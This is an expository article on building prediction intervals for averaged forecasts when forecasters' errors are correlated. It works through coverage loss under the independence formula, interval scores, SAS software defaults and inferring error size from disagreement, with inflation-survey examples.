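# Prediction intervals for combined forecasts when the forecasters' errors are correlated

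## Combined forecasts and what a prediction interval promises

A combined forecast merges several predictions of the same quantity into one, most often by averaging them. The people or models that make those predictions are its component forecasters. People who act on a combined forecast usually also want a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The width of that range depends on how much the component forecasters tend to err in the same direction, and intervals that treat their errors as independent are usually too narrow.

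In their review *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) trace the idea of combining forecasts to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably close to the truth. The modern literature grew out of a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who chose weights for two forecasts to minimize the variance of the combined error. Equal weights have since proved hard to beat. Averaging works best when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome, so that their errors cancel. Wang and colleagues add that this rarely happens, because forecasters mostly draw on overlapping information and use similar methods.

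### An average of five inflation forecasts

Suppose that in January 2026 five economists forecast euro area inflation for the year at 1.6%, 1.7%, 1.8%, 1.9% and 2.0%. Their average is 1.8%. These five forecasts are invented, but 1.8% was also the average of the 62 responses that the euro area's central bank, the ECB (2026), collected for its Survey of Professional Forecasters between 7 and 12 January. The bank had given every participant the same set of latest data.

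Then energy prices rose. The ECB's third-quarter report (2026) put the average forecast for 2026 at 2.7%, and at the end of October trend.at's *EZB hebt Inflationsprognose auf 3,0 Prozent an* (2026) gave the new figure as 3.0%. If inflation is 3.0%, the five economists will have missed by 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 percentage points, and their average by 1.2. Averaging evens out the small differences between their forecasts but does not reduce the 1.2-point error they have in common.

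Much the same happened in the United States. The Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), which had 33 participants, reported a median forecast of 6.0% for the annual rate of consumer price inflation in the second quarter, up from 2.7% three months earlier. Inman (2026), a property news outlet, attributed the jump to American and Israeli military action against Iran, which sharply raised energy prices. Doubling the size of the earlier panel would hardly have improved its forecast, since the extra economists would not have foreseen the military action either.

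### Errors and their correlation

Component forecaster $i$, where $i$ runs from 1 to $n$, gives a forecast $f_i$ of the outcome $y$. The forecast error is $e_i = y - f_i$, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. A forecaster is unbiased if its errors average zero over many occasions. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ is the average squared distance of the errors from their own mean, and its square root, the standard deviation $\sigma_i$, measures the typical size of an error in the units of the outcome.

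The combined forecast is a weighted average, $f_c = \sum_i w_i f_i$, with weights that sum to 1. Because they sum to 1, the outcome can go inside the sum:

$$y - f_c = \sum_i w_i (y - f_i) = \sum_i w_i e_i .$$

The combined error is therefore the same weighted average of the individual errors, so its size depends on how much those errors offset one another. The covariance of two forecasters' errors is the average product of the errors' deviations from their means. Dividing it by $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ gives the error correlation $\rho$, which ranges from −1 to 1, with lower values meaning that the errors offset each other more. The error covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. In practice, calculating Bates and Granger's weights requires estimating $\Sigma$.

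The correlation that matters is between the forecasters' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their forecasts. Two good forecasters' forecasts rise and fall together simply because inflation does, and that is no cause for concern. A single shared miss like that of 2026 can't show whether their errors are correlated, since a correlation describes a pattern over many occasions.

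### Coverage

A prediction interval runs from a lower endpoint $l$ to an upper endpoint $u$ and has a nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, the stated probability that the outcome will fall inside. For an unbiased forecaster with normal errors, the 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma_i$. The actual coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside. The usual estimate from $T$ past cases is the number of outcomes that fell inside their intervals divided by $T$, which *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, a 2020 survey of methods, calls the coverage rate. Intervals are calibrated when actual and nominal coverage agree.

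Estimating coverage by counting takes many cases. Ten years of quarterly forecasts give 40. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contained 36 of the 40 outcomes, the observed coverage would be 90%, but perfectly calibrated intervals would do that badly or worse about one time in seven, even if the 40 cases were independent.

Checking the whole forecast distribution gives more information from the same cases. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the probability that the distribution gave to values at or below the outcome. If a forecaster's distribution for inflation is normal with mean 1.8 and standard deviation 1, and inflation turns out to be 3.0%, the PIT is 0.88. Over many cases, a calibrated forecaster's PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) includes a histogram of PITs among its tools for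 checking calibration. The histogram is high at both ends when the distributions are too narrow, because too many outcomes fall in their tails, and has a hump in the middle when they are too wide. The central 95% interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT is between 0.025 and 0.975. Every other central interval corresponds to a range of PITs in the same way, so one histogram shows the coverage of them all.

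### Why width has to count: the interval score

An inflation forecast of "between −100% and 100%" will have perfect coverage but is too wide to be useful. Requiring exactly 95% coverage does not solve the problem, because a forecaster could meet that target by issuing this interval nineteen times out of twenty and one that is sure to miss the twentieth time.

The standard remedy is the interval score, which combines width and misses in one number. In the notation of Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, it is

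$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The forecaster pays the width of the interval every time, plus a penalty proportional to the distance by which the outcome lands outside. At 90% nominal coverage, as *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out, an extra unit of width costs 1 and a miss by one unit costs 20. At 95% the miss costs 40.

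The inflation forecast is again 1.8%, and we assume its errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Four people each put an interval around the forecast and label the interval 95%.

| Interval | Width | Actual coverage | Score if inflation is 3.0% | Average score over many forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 ± 1 | 2.00 | 68.3% | 10.00 | 8.67 |
| 1.8 ± 1.96 | 3.92 | 95.0% | 3.92 | 4.68 |
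| 1.8 ± 3 | 6.00 | 99.7% | 6.00 | 6.03 |
| 1.8 ± 10 | 20.00 | almost 100% | 20.00 | 20.00 |

The narrowest interval ends at 2.8, so an outcome of 3.0 falls 0.2 outside it and the interval scores 2.00 + 40 × 0.2 = 10.00. Had inflation been 2.0%, the same interval would have scored 2.00, the lowest and therefore best score of the four. Only averages over many forecasts are worth comparing for this reason, and the correct interval has the lowest average score.

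This result holds beyond the example. Moving the upper endpoint out by a tiny amount $\delta$ always adds $\delta$ to the score for the extra width, and reduces the score by $(2/\alpha)\delta$ whenever the outcome lies above the endpoint. The expected increase and reduction are equal when the probability of an outcome above the endpoint is $\alpha/2$, or 2.5% for a 95% interval. The same argument fixes the lower endpoint. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the endpoints she believes in. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and calls the interval score strictly proper. This is true of the two endpoints but not of the distribution behind them, because two distributions with the same 2.5% and 97.5% points get the same score even if they differ in between.

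Scoring several intervals at once mostly fixes this. The weighted interval score that Bracher and colleagues describe for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of American epidemic forecasts, averages over a median and eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%. It judges misses by how close they came. In one of their examples, the outcome is 190, far above what either of two forecasts suggested. The weighted interval score is better for the forecast whose quantiles came closer, while the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, is better for the more spread-out one. Bracher and colleagues think closeness is more useful for planning hospital beds, but they allow that the logarithmic score may suit users for whom a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

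### The average opinion and the outcome

Survey reports often draw a band around the average forecast, and readers tend to mistake it for a prediction interval. The ECB shades one standard deviation of the individual forecasts around its average path for economic growth. The Philadelphia Fed shades the middle half of its panel's ten-year inflation forecasts. Both bands describe disagreement, the variance of the component forecasts around their average at one moment. They don't show how far the actual growth or inflation rate may fall from the average forecast.

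A related mistake is to put a confidence interval around the average opinion. The five invented forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.16. If we treat the five economists as a random sample of the whole profession, the textbook 95% interval for the profession's average forecast runs from 1.60% to 2.00%. With 62 economists and the same spread, it would run from 1.76% to 1.84%. With thousands, it would shrink to almost nothing, because the uncertainty about an average opinion falls with the square root of the number of people asked. These intervals estimate what economists think on average, not what inflation will be, and none of them comes near 3.0%.

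A prediction interval for the outcome has to allow for all the forecasters' uncertainty, including about things none of them knows. Adding forecasters narrows the interval only as far as their errors cancel. The common error, which is the part all forecasters share, remains no matter how many forecasters are added.

### Which dependence is at issue

Here, "correlated forecast errors" means that different forecasters make similar errors about the same outcome. For example, two economists might both forecast 2026 inflation too low. This correlation determines how much averaging their forecasts helps.

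Errors can also depend on one another over time, as when a forecaster who was too low this quarter is too low again the next. This matters when forecasting a whole path, and it makes past forecasts less informative, since forty quarters of persistent errors hold less information than forty unrelated ones. A forecaster's errors could still be unrelated from quarter to quarter even if she shared nearly all of them with her colleagues. Errors about different outcomes can also be related, such as those about inflation and growth, or about deaths in neighbouring states. Bracher and colleagues note that the most common test for comparing two forecasting methods has no widely accepted extension to forecasts for many series or places at once. Wang and colleagues leave out of their review the problem of making regional forecasts add up to the national forecast.

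### Three routes to a combined interval

The most direct way to build a prediction interval is to put it around the combined point forecast, for instance at plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the combined error. This requires that standard deviation, which can come from $\Sigma$ or from the combined forecast's past errors.

Another method is to combine the forecasters' whole distributions. The ECB asks its respondents for the probability that inflation will fall in each of several ranges, and it publishes the average of their answers. A weighted average of distributions like this is called a linear pool, and its 2.5% and 97.5% points are the ends of a 95% interval.

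The remaining method combines the endpoints of the component intervals, most simply by averaging the lower endpoints and the upper endpoints separately. The resulting interval is exactly as wide as the component intervals are on average. The statistician Peter Ellis considered this method in freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016), after a quick search turned up little advice on intervals for combined forecasts. He was unsure why averaging would help if the original intervals were too narrow.

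The routes can give different intervals from the same forecasters. The first calculation accounts for correlation between the forecasters' errors through $\Sigma$. The plain averages of distributions or endpoints don't use it, so they return the same interval whether the errors are unrelated or identical.

A simple case where the right answer is known helps to compare the methods on equal terms. In this case, five unbiased forecasters have normal errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between every pair of errors is 0.7, and all five forecasts get equal weight. With this correlation, when one forecaster is too low by 1, each of the others is too low by 0.7 on average, and any two of them miss on the same side about three times in four. This case is easier than any real panel because the standard deviations and correlations don't have to be estimated. Each forecaster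 alone needs an interval of ±1.96 for 95% coverage. Their average should need a narrower interval because the five errors are not identical.

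## The independence formula and the coverage it loses

How much narrower the interval around an average should be depends on the variance of the combined error. That error is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i e_i$, so its variance comes from squaring the sum and averaging the result over many occasions. With two unbiased forecasters the square is

$$(w_1e_1+w_2e_2)^2 = w_1^2e_1^2 + w_2^2e_2^2 + 2w_1w_2e_1e_2 .$$

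On average $e_1^2$ equals $\sigma_1^2$, $e_2^2$ equals $\sigma_2^2$, and the product $e_1e_2$ equals the covariance $\rho_{12}\sigma_1\sigma_2$, where $\rho_{12}$ is the correlation between the two forecasters' errors. With $n$ forecasters there is one squared term for each forecaster and one cross term for each pair:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_c) = w'\Sigma w = \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{j<i} w_i w_j\,\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j .$$

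In the compact form $w'\Sigma w$, $w$ is the column of weights, $w'$ is the same weights written as a row, and $\Sigma$ is the error covariance matrix. The expression equals the sum of all the entries of $\Sigma$, each multiplied by the weights for its row and column.

Blair, Leonard and Elsheimer (2012) write the variance this way in *Combined Forecasts*, a paper about forecasting software from the statistics company SAS. They then give the simpler version for uncorrelated errors. In that case every $\rho_{ij}$ is zero, so the second sum disappears and leaves the independence formula, $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$. When errors are positively correlated and the weights are positive, every term this formula omits is positive, so the variance it gives is too small.

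### Five forecasters with a correlation of 0.7

In the example of five forecasters, each weight is 0.2 and each standard deviation is 1. Each forecaster's own variance contributes 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.20. The ten pairs each contribute 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.056, for a total of 0.56. The true variance is therefore 0.76 and the true standard deviation is 0.872. The independence formula includes only the 0.20 and gives a standard deviation of 0.447, about half the true value.

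A correct 95% interval is the average of the five forecasts ±1.71, only 13% narrower than the ±1.96 interval for one forecaster alone. The independence formula gives ±0.88, which is 55% narrower than the single-forecaster interval. That half-width is barely more than one true standard deviation of the average's error, so a normal error stays within it 68.5% of the time. Outcomes fall outside these nominal 95% intervals more than six times as often as they should.

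If the five economists who forecast inflation of 1.8% on average had errors like these, measured in percentage points, the independence formula would give an interval from 0.92% to 2.68%. The correct interval runs from 0.09% to 3.51%. Inflation of 3.0% is well inside the correct interval but outside the independence formula's interval.

The interval score from the previous section measures how much worse this makes the intervals. The table gives the average score over many forecasts, where lower scores are better. The table also includes a crude alternative that assumes all five errors are perfectly correlated, so that averaging doesn't help at all.

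| Forecast and interval | Assumed standard deviation | Width | Actual coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five, independence formula | 0.447 | 1.75 | 68.5% | 7.50 |
| Average of five, correct variance | 0.872 | 3.42 | 95.0% | 4.08 |
| Average of five, perfect correlation assumed | 1.000 | 3.92 | 97.5% | 4.22 |
| One forecaster alone | 1.000 | 3.92 | 95.0% | 4.68 |

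The average is a better point forecast than any of the five forecasts in it. But its interval, when computed with the independence formula, scores much worse than a single forecaster's. Someone who needs the interval more than the point forecast would do better to pick one of the five forecasts at random.

### Coverage for other numbers of forecasters

The same calculation works for any number of equally accurate forecasters with equal weights and one correlation $\rho$ between every pair. Each weight is $1/n$. The $n$ own-variance terms are $\sigma^2/n^2$ each and add up to $\sigma^2/n$. The covariance matrix has $n(n-1)$ entries off its diagonal, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$, and they contribute $\rho\sigma^2(n-1)/n$. The sum is

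$$\mathrm{Var}(e_c) = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The second way of writing it shows the independence formula's answer, $\sigma^2/n$, multiplied by a correction. The true standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}$ times the assumed one, so an interval that should reach 1.96 true standard deviations to each side reaches only 1.96 divided by that root. For unbiased, jointly normal errors the actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval is

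$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}\right)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The forecasters' accuracy $\sigma$ has cancelled out. A panel of excellent forecasters loses as much coverage as a panel of poor ones if the errors are equally correlated.

| Error correlation | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
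| 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 93.8% | 90.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% | 58.0% |
| 0.3 | 91.4% | 81.4% | 69.2% | 55.1% | 37.9% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 74.2% | 59.7% | 45.5% | 30.2% |
| 0.7 | 86.7% | 68.5% | 53.2% | 39.6% | 25.9% |
| 0.9 | 84.5% | 63.9% | 48.4% | 35.5% | 23.0% |

Coverage falls along every row except the first. The independence formula shrinks the interval towards zero width in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the true standard deviation can't fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.7, twelve forecasters are enough to bring the coverage of a "95%" interval below one half. A panel of 62, the size of the ECB's in January 2026, would have coverage of 23%. Larger panels therefore get worse intervals from this formula, even though their point forecasts are slightly better.

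Even small correlations matter when there are many forecasters. Fifty forecasters have 50 variances and 2,450 covariances between them, counting each pair twice, so the covariances can add up to more than the variances even when each one is tiny. A correlation of 0.02, too small to see on a scatter plot, roughly doubles the variance of their average. Correlation does less harm with two forecasters, where coverage would still be 83% even if their errors were identical.

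Intervals at levels other than 95% also lose coverage. In the example of five forecasters, a nominal 80% interval contains the outcome 49% of the time, and a nominal 99% interval contains it 81% of the time.

All of these figures take $\sigma$ as known. Estimating it from the forecasters' disagreement can make the intervals far narrower still.

### The equivalent number of independent forecasters

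Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, turned the same arithmetic into a headcount. They considered sources that estimate one quantity with jointly normal errors, and asked how many independent sources would be as informative as the dependent ones. The average of $k$ independent forecasters has variance $\sigma^2/k$. Setting that equal to the true variance of the correlated average and solving for $k$ gives

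$$k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For five forecasters with a correlation of 0.7, $k$ is 5/3.8, or about 1.32, so together they are worth about one and a third independent forecasters. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation raises $k$ toward $1/\rho$ but never above it. This limit is 1.43 at a correlation of 0.7, 2 at 0.5, and 10 at 0.1.

| Number of forecasters, correlation 0.7 | Equivalent independent forecasters | Correct 95% interval | Interval from the independence formula |
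|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | ±1.96 | ±1.96 |
| 2 | 1.18 | ±1.81 | ±1.39 |
| 5 | 1.32 | ±1.71 | ±0.88 |
| 10 | 1.37 | ±1.67 | ±0.62 |
| 50 | 1.42 | ±1.65 | ±0.28 |
| No limit | 1.43 | ±1.64 | ±0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the second forecaster, who adds 0.18 of an independent one. The third adds 0.07 and the fifth less than 0.03. Clemen and Winkler stress how quickly the value of another source can fall when the sources are dependent. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a follow-up by others in the same journal, calls this finding "surprising" in its subtitle and sets out to explain the intuition behind it.

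Suppose a sixth forecaster joins the five, with a standard deviation of 1 and errors uncorrelated with theirs. With equal weights, the variance of the average falls from 0.76 to 0.56, which makes the six equivalent to 1.8 independent forecasters. That is more than any number of forecasters like the first five could reach. With the best weights, which give her 43% and each of the others about 11%, the six are equivalent to 2.3.

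The ceiling of $1/\rho$ assumes that every new forecaster is as accurate as the existing ones and that the correlation between any two forecasters' errors stays at $\rho$. That is plausible for a panel that grows by recruiting economists from similar banks. A panel that looks for forecasters with different data or methods may lower that correlation as it grows, which would raise the ceiling.

The formula can also be used when the correlations differ between pairs. If the forecasters are equally accurate and have equal weights, only the sum of the covariances matters, so the average correlation over all pairs can replace $\rho$. Suppose three of five forecasters use nearly the same model and have error correlations of 0.9 with each other, while the other seven pairs have correlations of 0.3. The average is 0.48, and the independence formula's 95% intervals cover about 75% of outcomes. But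 equal weights are not the best choice here, because they count the shared model three times.

### Forecasters of unequal accuracy

If some forecasters are more accurate than others, the coverage formula survives with one change. Suppose every pair still has the correlation $\rho$, and define

$$m = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2}.$$

The true variance is then $1+(m-1)\rho$ times the independence formula's, with $m$ in place of $n$. If the weights are positive, $m$ can't exceed $n$, and it equals $n$ when every product $w_i\sigma_i$ is the same. So when the weights are equal but the forecasters' accuracy differs, the interval loses a little less coverage. If the five standard deviations are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5, then $m$ is 4.44, and the coverage at a correlation of 0.7 is 71%, compared with 68.5% when the standard deviations are equal.

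The equivalent number of forecasters is affected much more. The average of these five forecasts has an error with a standard deviation of 0.876, almost the same as before, but the best forecaster's error now has a standard deviation of 0.5. In units of that forecaster, the equally weighted panel is equivalent to a third of one forecaster. The equivalent number means little when the forecasters differ this much, unless we also state which forecaster is the unit and how the weights were chosen.

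Choosing weights to minimize the variance, as Bates and Granger did, keeps a panel from doing worse than its best member. But it can't make a weak forecaster valuable if her errors are highly correlated with the others'. Suppose two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.7, and the first's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the second's have a standard deviation of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, the best weight for her forecast is exactly zero, even though it is informative on its own.

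If she is less accurate than that, her best weight is negative. For example, if her errors have a standard deviation of 2, the weights are 1.18 for the accurate forecaster and −0.18 for her. Her weight is negative because she tends to make the same errors as the accurate forecaster, only larger. When her forecast is the higher of the two, both are probably too high, so the combined forecast goes below the lower one.

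### When the intervals come out too wide

With weights of opposite signs, a positive correlation reduces the variance of the combined error, and the independence formula leaves out that reduction. In the case just described, the correct 95% interval is ±1.89. The formula gives ±2.42, which has 98.8% coverage and is wider than the accurate forecaster's own interval of ±1.96. Negative weights occur in practice, as in a SAS manual (1999) that shows a combination with weights from a regression, some of them negative.

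Negative correlation between the errors also makes the independence formula's interval too wide when the weights are positive. If the correlation between each pair of the five forecasters were −0.1, the standard deviation of their average would be 0.346, and a correct interval would be ±0.68. The independence formula would still give ±0.88, with a coverage of 98.9%. The average would be as accurate as that of 8.3 independent forecasters, because negatively correlated errors tend to offset each other more than unrelated ones do.

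A variance can't be negative, so $1+(n-1)\rho$ can't be either, and a correlation shared by all pairs can't be lower than $-1/(n-1)$. That limit is −1 for two forecasters, −0.25 for five and about −0.02 for fifty. It gets closer to zero as the panel grows because many forecasters can't all err in opposite directions to one another. With positive weights, then, negative correlation makes intervals too wide mainly in small combinations.

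Blair and colleagues combined two models of monthly oil production in the central Gulf of Mexico from 1996 to 2006. One is an ARIMA model, which predicts from past values and past errors, and the other uses exponential smoothing, which gives recent data more weight. When production changed abruptly around August 2005, one model forecast too much and the other too little. Over the last six months, the average percentage error was 22.8% for the ARIMA model, 18.7% for exponential smoothing, and 7.8% for the simple average of the two.

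Six months of opposite errors show how combining forecasts can help, but they don't establish that these two models' errors are negatively correlated in general, so they are a poor basis for a prediction interval. Blair and colleagues report that in the earlier years the average differed little from either model's forecasts, so the two models' errors must have been nearly the same and averaging would have achieved very little.

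### The formula in forecasting software

SAS's forecasting software uses the independence formula. Its documentation page *Forecast Combination Models* gives the standard error of a combined forecast as $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\hat\sigma_i^2}$, where $\hat\sigma_i$ is the estimated standard deviation of component $i$'s error. The interval extends above and below the combined forecast by this standard error times the usual normal multiplier. SAS adds that the component errors may be positively correlated in practice, so the limits "may be too narrow".

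The 1999 manual already mentioned that the limits ignore the covariance between the errors, but not whether this is likely to make the intervals too narrow or too wide. It describes the calculation as a weighted average of the components' mean square errors, which, taken literally, would be a different and much safer method. For five equally weighted forecasts with error variances of 1, the weighted average is 1, whereas the independence formula squares the weights first and gives 0.2. Following the description instead of the formula would produce intervals with 97.5% coverage in our example.

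Blair and colleagues describe STDERR, a setting available in SAS by 2012. Its default value, DIAG, made the software use only the diagonal of $\Sigma$, and so treat the errors as uncorrelated. Users who wanted the software to estimate the correlations from past errors had to change the setting.

The narrow intervals would have been easy to overlook. In Blair and colleagues' examples, the software compares the combined forecast with its components on held-out data and picks a winner by average percentage error. This measure depends only on the point forecasts, so a combination can win with accurate point forecasts and a badly calibrated interval.

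The problem becomes visible when a component has no forecast for some date. By default, the software then rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. If one of two equally accurate forecasts drops out, the independence formula's interval becomes 41% wider. If the correlation between the errors is 0.7, it should become only 8% wider, because the second forecast was contributing little. A user looking at a chart of these intervals might think the future had suddenly become much less certain, when most of the change came from the formula.

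It is unclear whether zero correlation is still the default. SAS's July 2026 documentation still has a chapter on the computations behind combined forecasts. Another part of it, *Time Series Model Package*, describes a tool that combines forecasts and lets the user set options individually, but the overview gives no default for the standard error. Users of the current software should check this setting before relying on the intervals.

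The old default, the independence formula, has some merit because it needs only the components' own standard errors, which the software has already calculated. Estimating correlations relies on past errors and, as Blair and colleagues point out, assumes that the errors' statistical behaviour stays the same over time. That assumption failed badly for the Gulf of Mexico models. But assuming perfect correlation needs no extra data either, and with positive weights it gives an interval that is never too narrow, provided that the errors are unbiased and normal and the components' standard deviations are right.

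The two mistakes also worsen the interval score by different amounts. If the five forecasters' errors are independent, assuming perfect correlation gives an average score of 3.92, which is 1.8 points worse than the correct interval's 2.09. If the correlation is 0.7, assuming independence worsens the score by 3.4 points. A default of zero therefore makes sense only when there is good reason to think that the errors are nearly uncorrelated, and there seldom is when forecasters work from the same data.

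## Shared errors and what disagreement can reveal

Forecasters' errors are usually correlated because part of each error is common to the whole panel. Economists separate this part from the rest with a factor model, which writes forecaster $i$'s error about one outcome as

$$e_i = b_i + c + u_i .$$

The bias $b_i$ is the forecaster's average error over many occasions. The common error $c$ varies from one occasion to the next but is the same for every forecaster. The individual error $u_i$ is the rest of that forecaster's error. Both $c$ and $u_i$ average zero. In the simplest version of the model, the individual errors are unrelated to the common error and to one another.

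If $c$ has variance $\sigma_c^2$ and every $u_i$ has variance $\sigma_u^2$, each forecaster's error has variance $\sigma^2=\sigma_c^2+\sigma_u^2$. Any two forecasters' errors have only $c$ in common, so their covariance is $\sigma_c^2$ and their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_u^2}.$$

The error correlation is therefore the common error's share of each forecaster's error variance. In the example of five forecasters with a correlation of 0.7, the common error has a variance of 0.7 and each individual error has a variance of 0.3. Averaging divides the 0.3 by five and leaves the 0.7 unchanged, which gives the variance of 0.76 from the previous section.

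The correlation between forecasters' errors can rise when each forecaster improves, so a high correlation is not a sign of bad forecasting. If the five forecasters cut their individual variances from 0.3 to 0.1, each would be more accurate, but the correlation between their errors would rise to 0.875. The variance of their average would fall only from 0.76 to 0.72.

### Where the common error comes from

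Forecasters who start from the same information share its flaws. If a statistical office's first estimate of inflation is too low, everyone who relies on it starts from the wrong number. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, warns that experts who share information, tools and contacts tend to hold similar opinions, which makes the range of their forecasts more likely to understate the uncertainty.

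Shared methods can have an even stronger effect. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the American Forecast Hub from July 2020 to December 2022. Error correlations were often above 0.95 within some groups of similar models, but much weaker or even negative between groups. The Hub's 28 models therefore amounted to a few families. Combining them improved on the individual models by 34%, compared with the 97% possible if their errors had been independent. If both percentages refer to error variance, 28 equally accurate models with an error correlation of about 0.65 would also achieve 34%, though bias in the models probably explains some of the shortfall. A statistical model of such a panel needs a shared error for each family in addition to the one common to all the forecasters.

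Imitation can make a panel look more certain without improving its combined forecast. Suppose each of our five forecasters sees the group's average and moves her own forecast halfway towards it. The average doesn't change, so its error variance is still 0.76. Each forecaster's own error variance falls from 1 to 0.82, because the average was more accurate than her first forecast. But the forecasts are half as far apart, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.7 to 0.91. If forecasters instead copy an outdated published figure, their forecasts also move closer together, but the average gets worse.

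Events that nobody could have foreseen, such as the jump in energy prices in 2026, also cause shared errors, even among forecasters who use different data and methods and never speak to each other. A panel can reduce the other sources of shared error by recruiting people who work differently, but not this one.

### Close agreement and large errors

A forecast is the outcome minus its error, so the distance between forecaster $i$ and the panel's average $\bar f$ is

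$$f_i-\bar f = -(b_i-\bar b)-(u_i-\bar u),$$

where bars mark averages over the panel. The outcome and the common error have both cancelled, and so has any bias that all the forecasters share. Disagreement depends only on how the forecasters differ, and it would be the same if the common error were zero or enormous.

An identity that holds for any set of forecasts and any outcome makes the relationship exact:

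$$\frac1n\sum_i (y-f_i)^2 = (y-\bar f)^2+\frac1n\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

The average squared error of the forecasters equals the squared error of their average forecast plus their disagreement. The five invented inflation forecasts of 1.6% to 2.0% have a disagreement of 0.02. When inflation turns out to be 3.0%, the forecasters' average squared error is 1.46, of which 1.44 is the squared error of their average forecast. If inflation had been exactly 1.8%, their average squared error would have been 0.02 and the average forecast would have had no error. The disagreement is the same in both cases, so nobody could have used it in January to predict which would occur.

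Disagreement measures the benefit of averaging. In this case, the squared error of the average forecast is 0.02 lower than the forecasters' average squared error, whatever inflation turns out to be, and anyone can calculate this difference before the outcome is known. When forecasters nearly agree, averaging improves accuracy very little, and the average forecast needs nearly as wide an interval as a single forecaster's does.

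Disagreement can still be a warning sign if the common and individual errors tend to grow together, for instance because a crisis makes the future harder to predict and divides opinion. Whether they do depends on the panel and can only be settled with data. If the variances of both kinds of error are constant and the errors are normal, a large error in the average forecast is no more likely in a quarter with unusually high disagreement than in any other.

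### Inferring the size of errors from disagreement

A new panel has no past errors to learn from, so it's tempting to estimate the forecasters' accuracy from the spread of their current forecasts. Let $d^2$ be the disagreement with $n-1$ in place of $n$ as the divisor, the usual correction when estimating a variance from a sample. If the forecasters have equal biases, $d^2$ is on average equal to $\sigma_u^2$, or $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Each forecaster's total variance is therefore

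$$\sigma^2=\frac{d^2}{1-\rho}.$$

Putting this into the formula for the variance of an equally weighted average gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_c)=d^2\left[\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}+\frac1n\right].$$

As before, less of the error cancels when the correlation is higher. The visible disagreement is now also a smaller part of each forecaster's error, so the same disagreement implies larger errors. When we know $\sigma$, raising the correlation from 0 to 1 multiplies the variance of a five-forecaster average by five. If we instead infer $\sigma$ from disagreement, the variance for a given amount of disagreement grows without bound as the correlation approaches 1.

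The five invented forecasts average 1.8% and have a $d^2$ of 0.025. The table shows the interval around that average for each assumed correlation.

| Assumed error correlation | Inferred standard deviation of one forecaster's error | 95% interval for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 1.66% to 1.94% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 1.46% to 2.14% |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 1.31% to 2.29% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.86% to 2.74% |
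| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.44% to 3.16% |
| 0.99 | 1.58 | −1.29% to 4.89% |

At a correlation of zero the variance is $d^2/n$, which is the squared standard error of the average opinion. So a person who estimates accuracy from disagreement and also assumes independent errors is mistaking a confidence interval for what economists think on average for a prediction interval for inflation. In the example with a true correlation of 0.7, where $d^2$ is 0.3 on average, this interval is about ±0.48 and would contain the outcome only 42% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the interval from the independence formula when $\sigma$ is known.

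This calculation helps to explain a result from Magnus and Vasnev (2023), who examined in *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast* why forecasts from the Bank of Japan and the ECB so often look more precise than they are. They found that ignoring correlation was harmful in most cases, and that credible bands required either estimating the correlation from past data or imposing one above 0.7. In the 2021 working paper, which covered only the Bank of Japan, they also found that reasonable bands needed a correlation above 0.7 in most cases.

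Magnus and Vasnev also show that when three or more forecasts are combined, the estimated variance increases without bound as the correlation increases. Their intuition is that similar forecasts provide little information if we know they are highly correlated. The formula above behaves the same way, but it also does so with two forecasts, so their estimator probably differs from it. For five forecasters, the formula makes the interval 3.6 times as wide at a correlation of 0.7 as at zero, which could easily turn a far too narrow interval into a plausible one.

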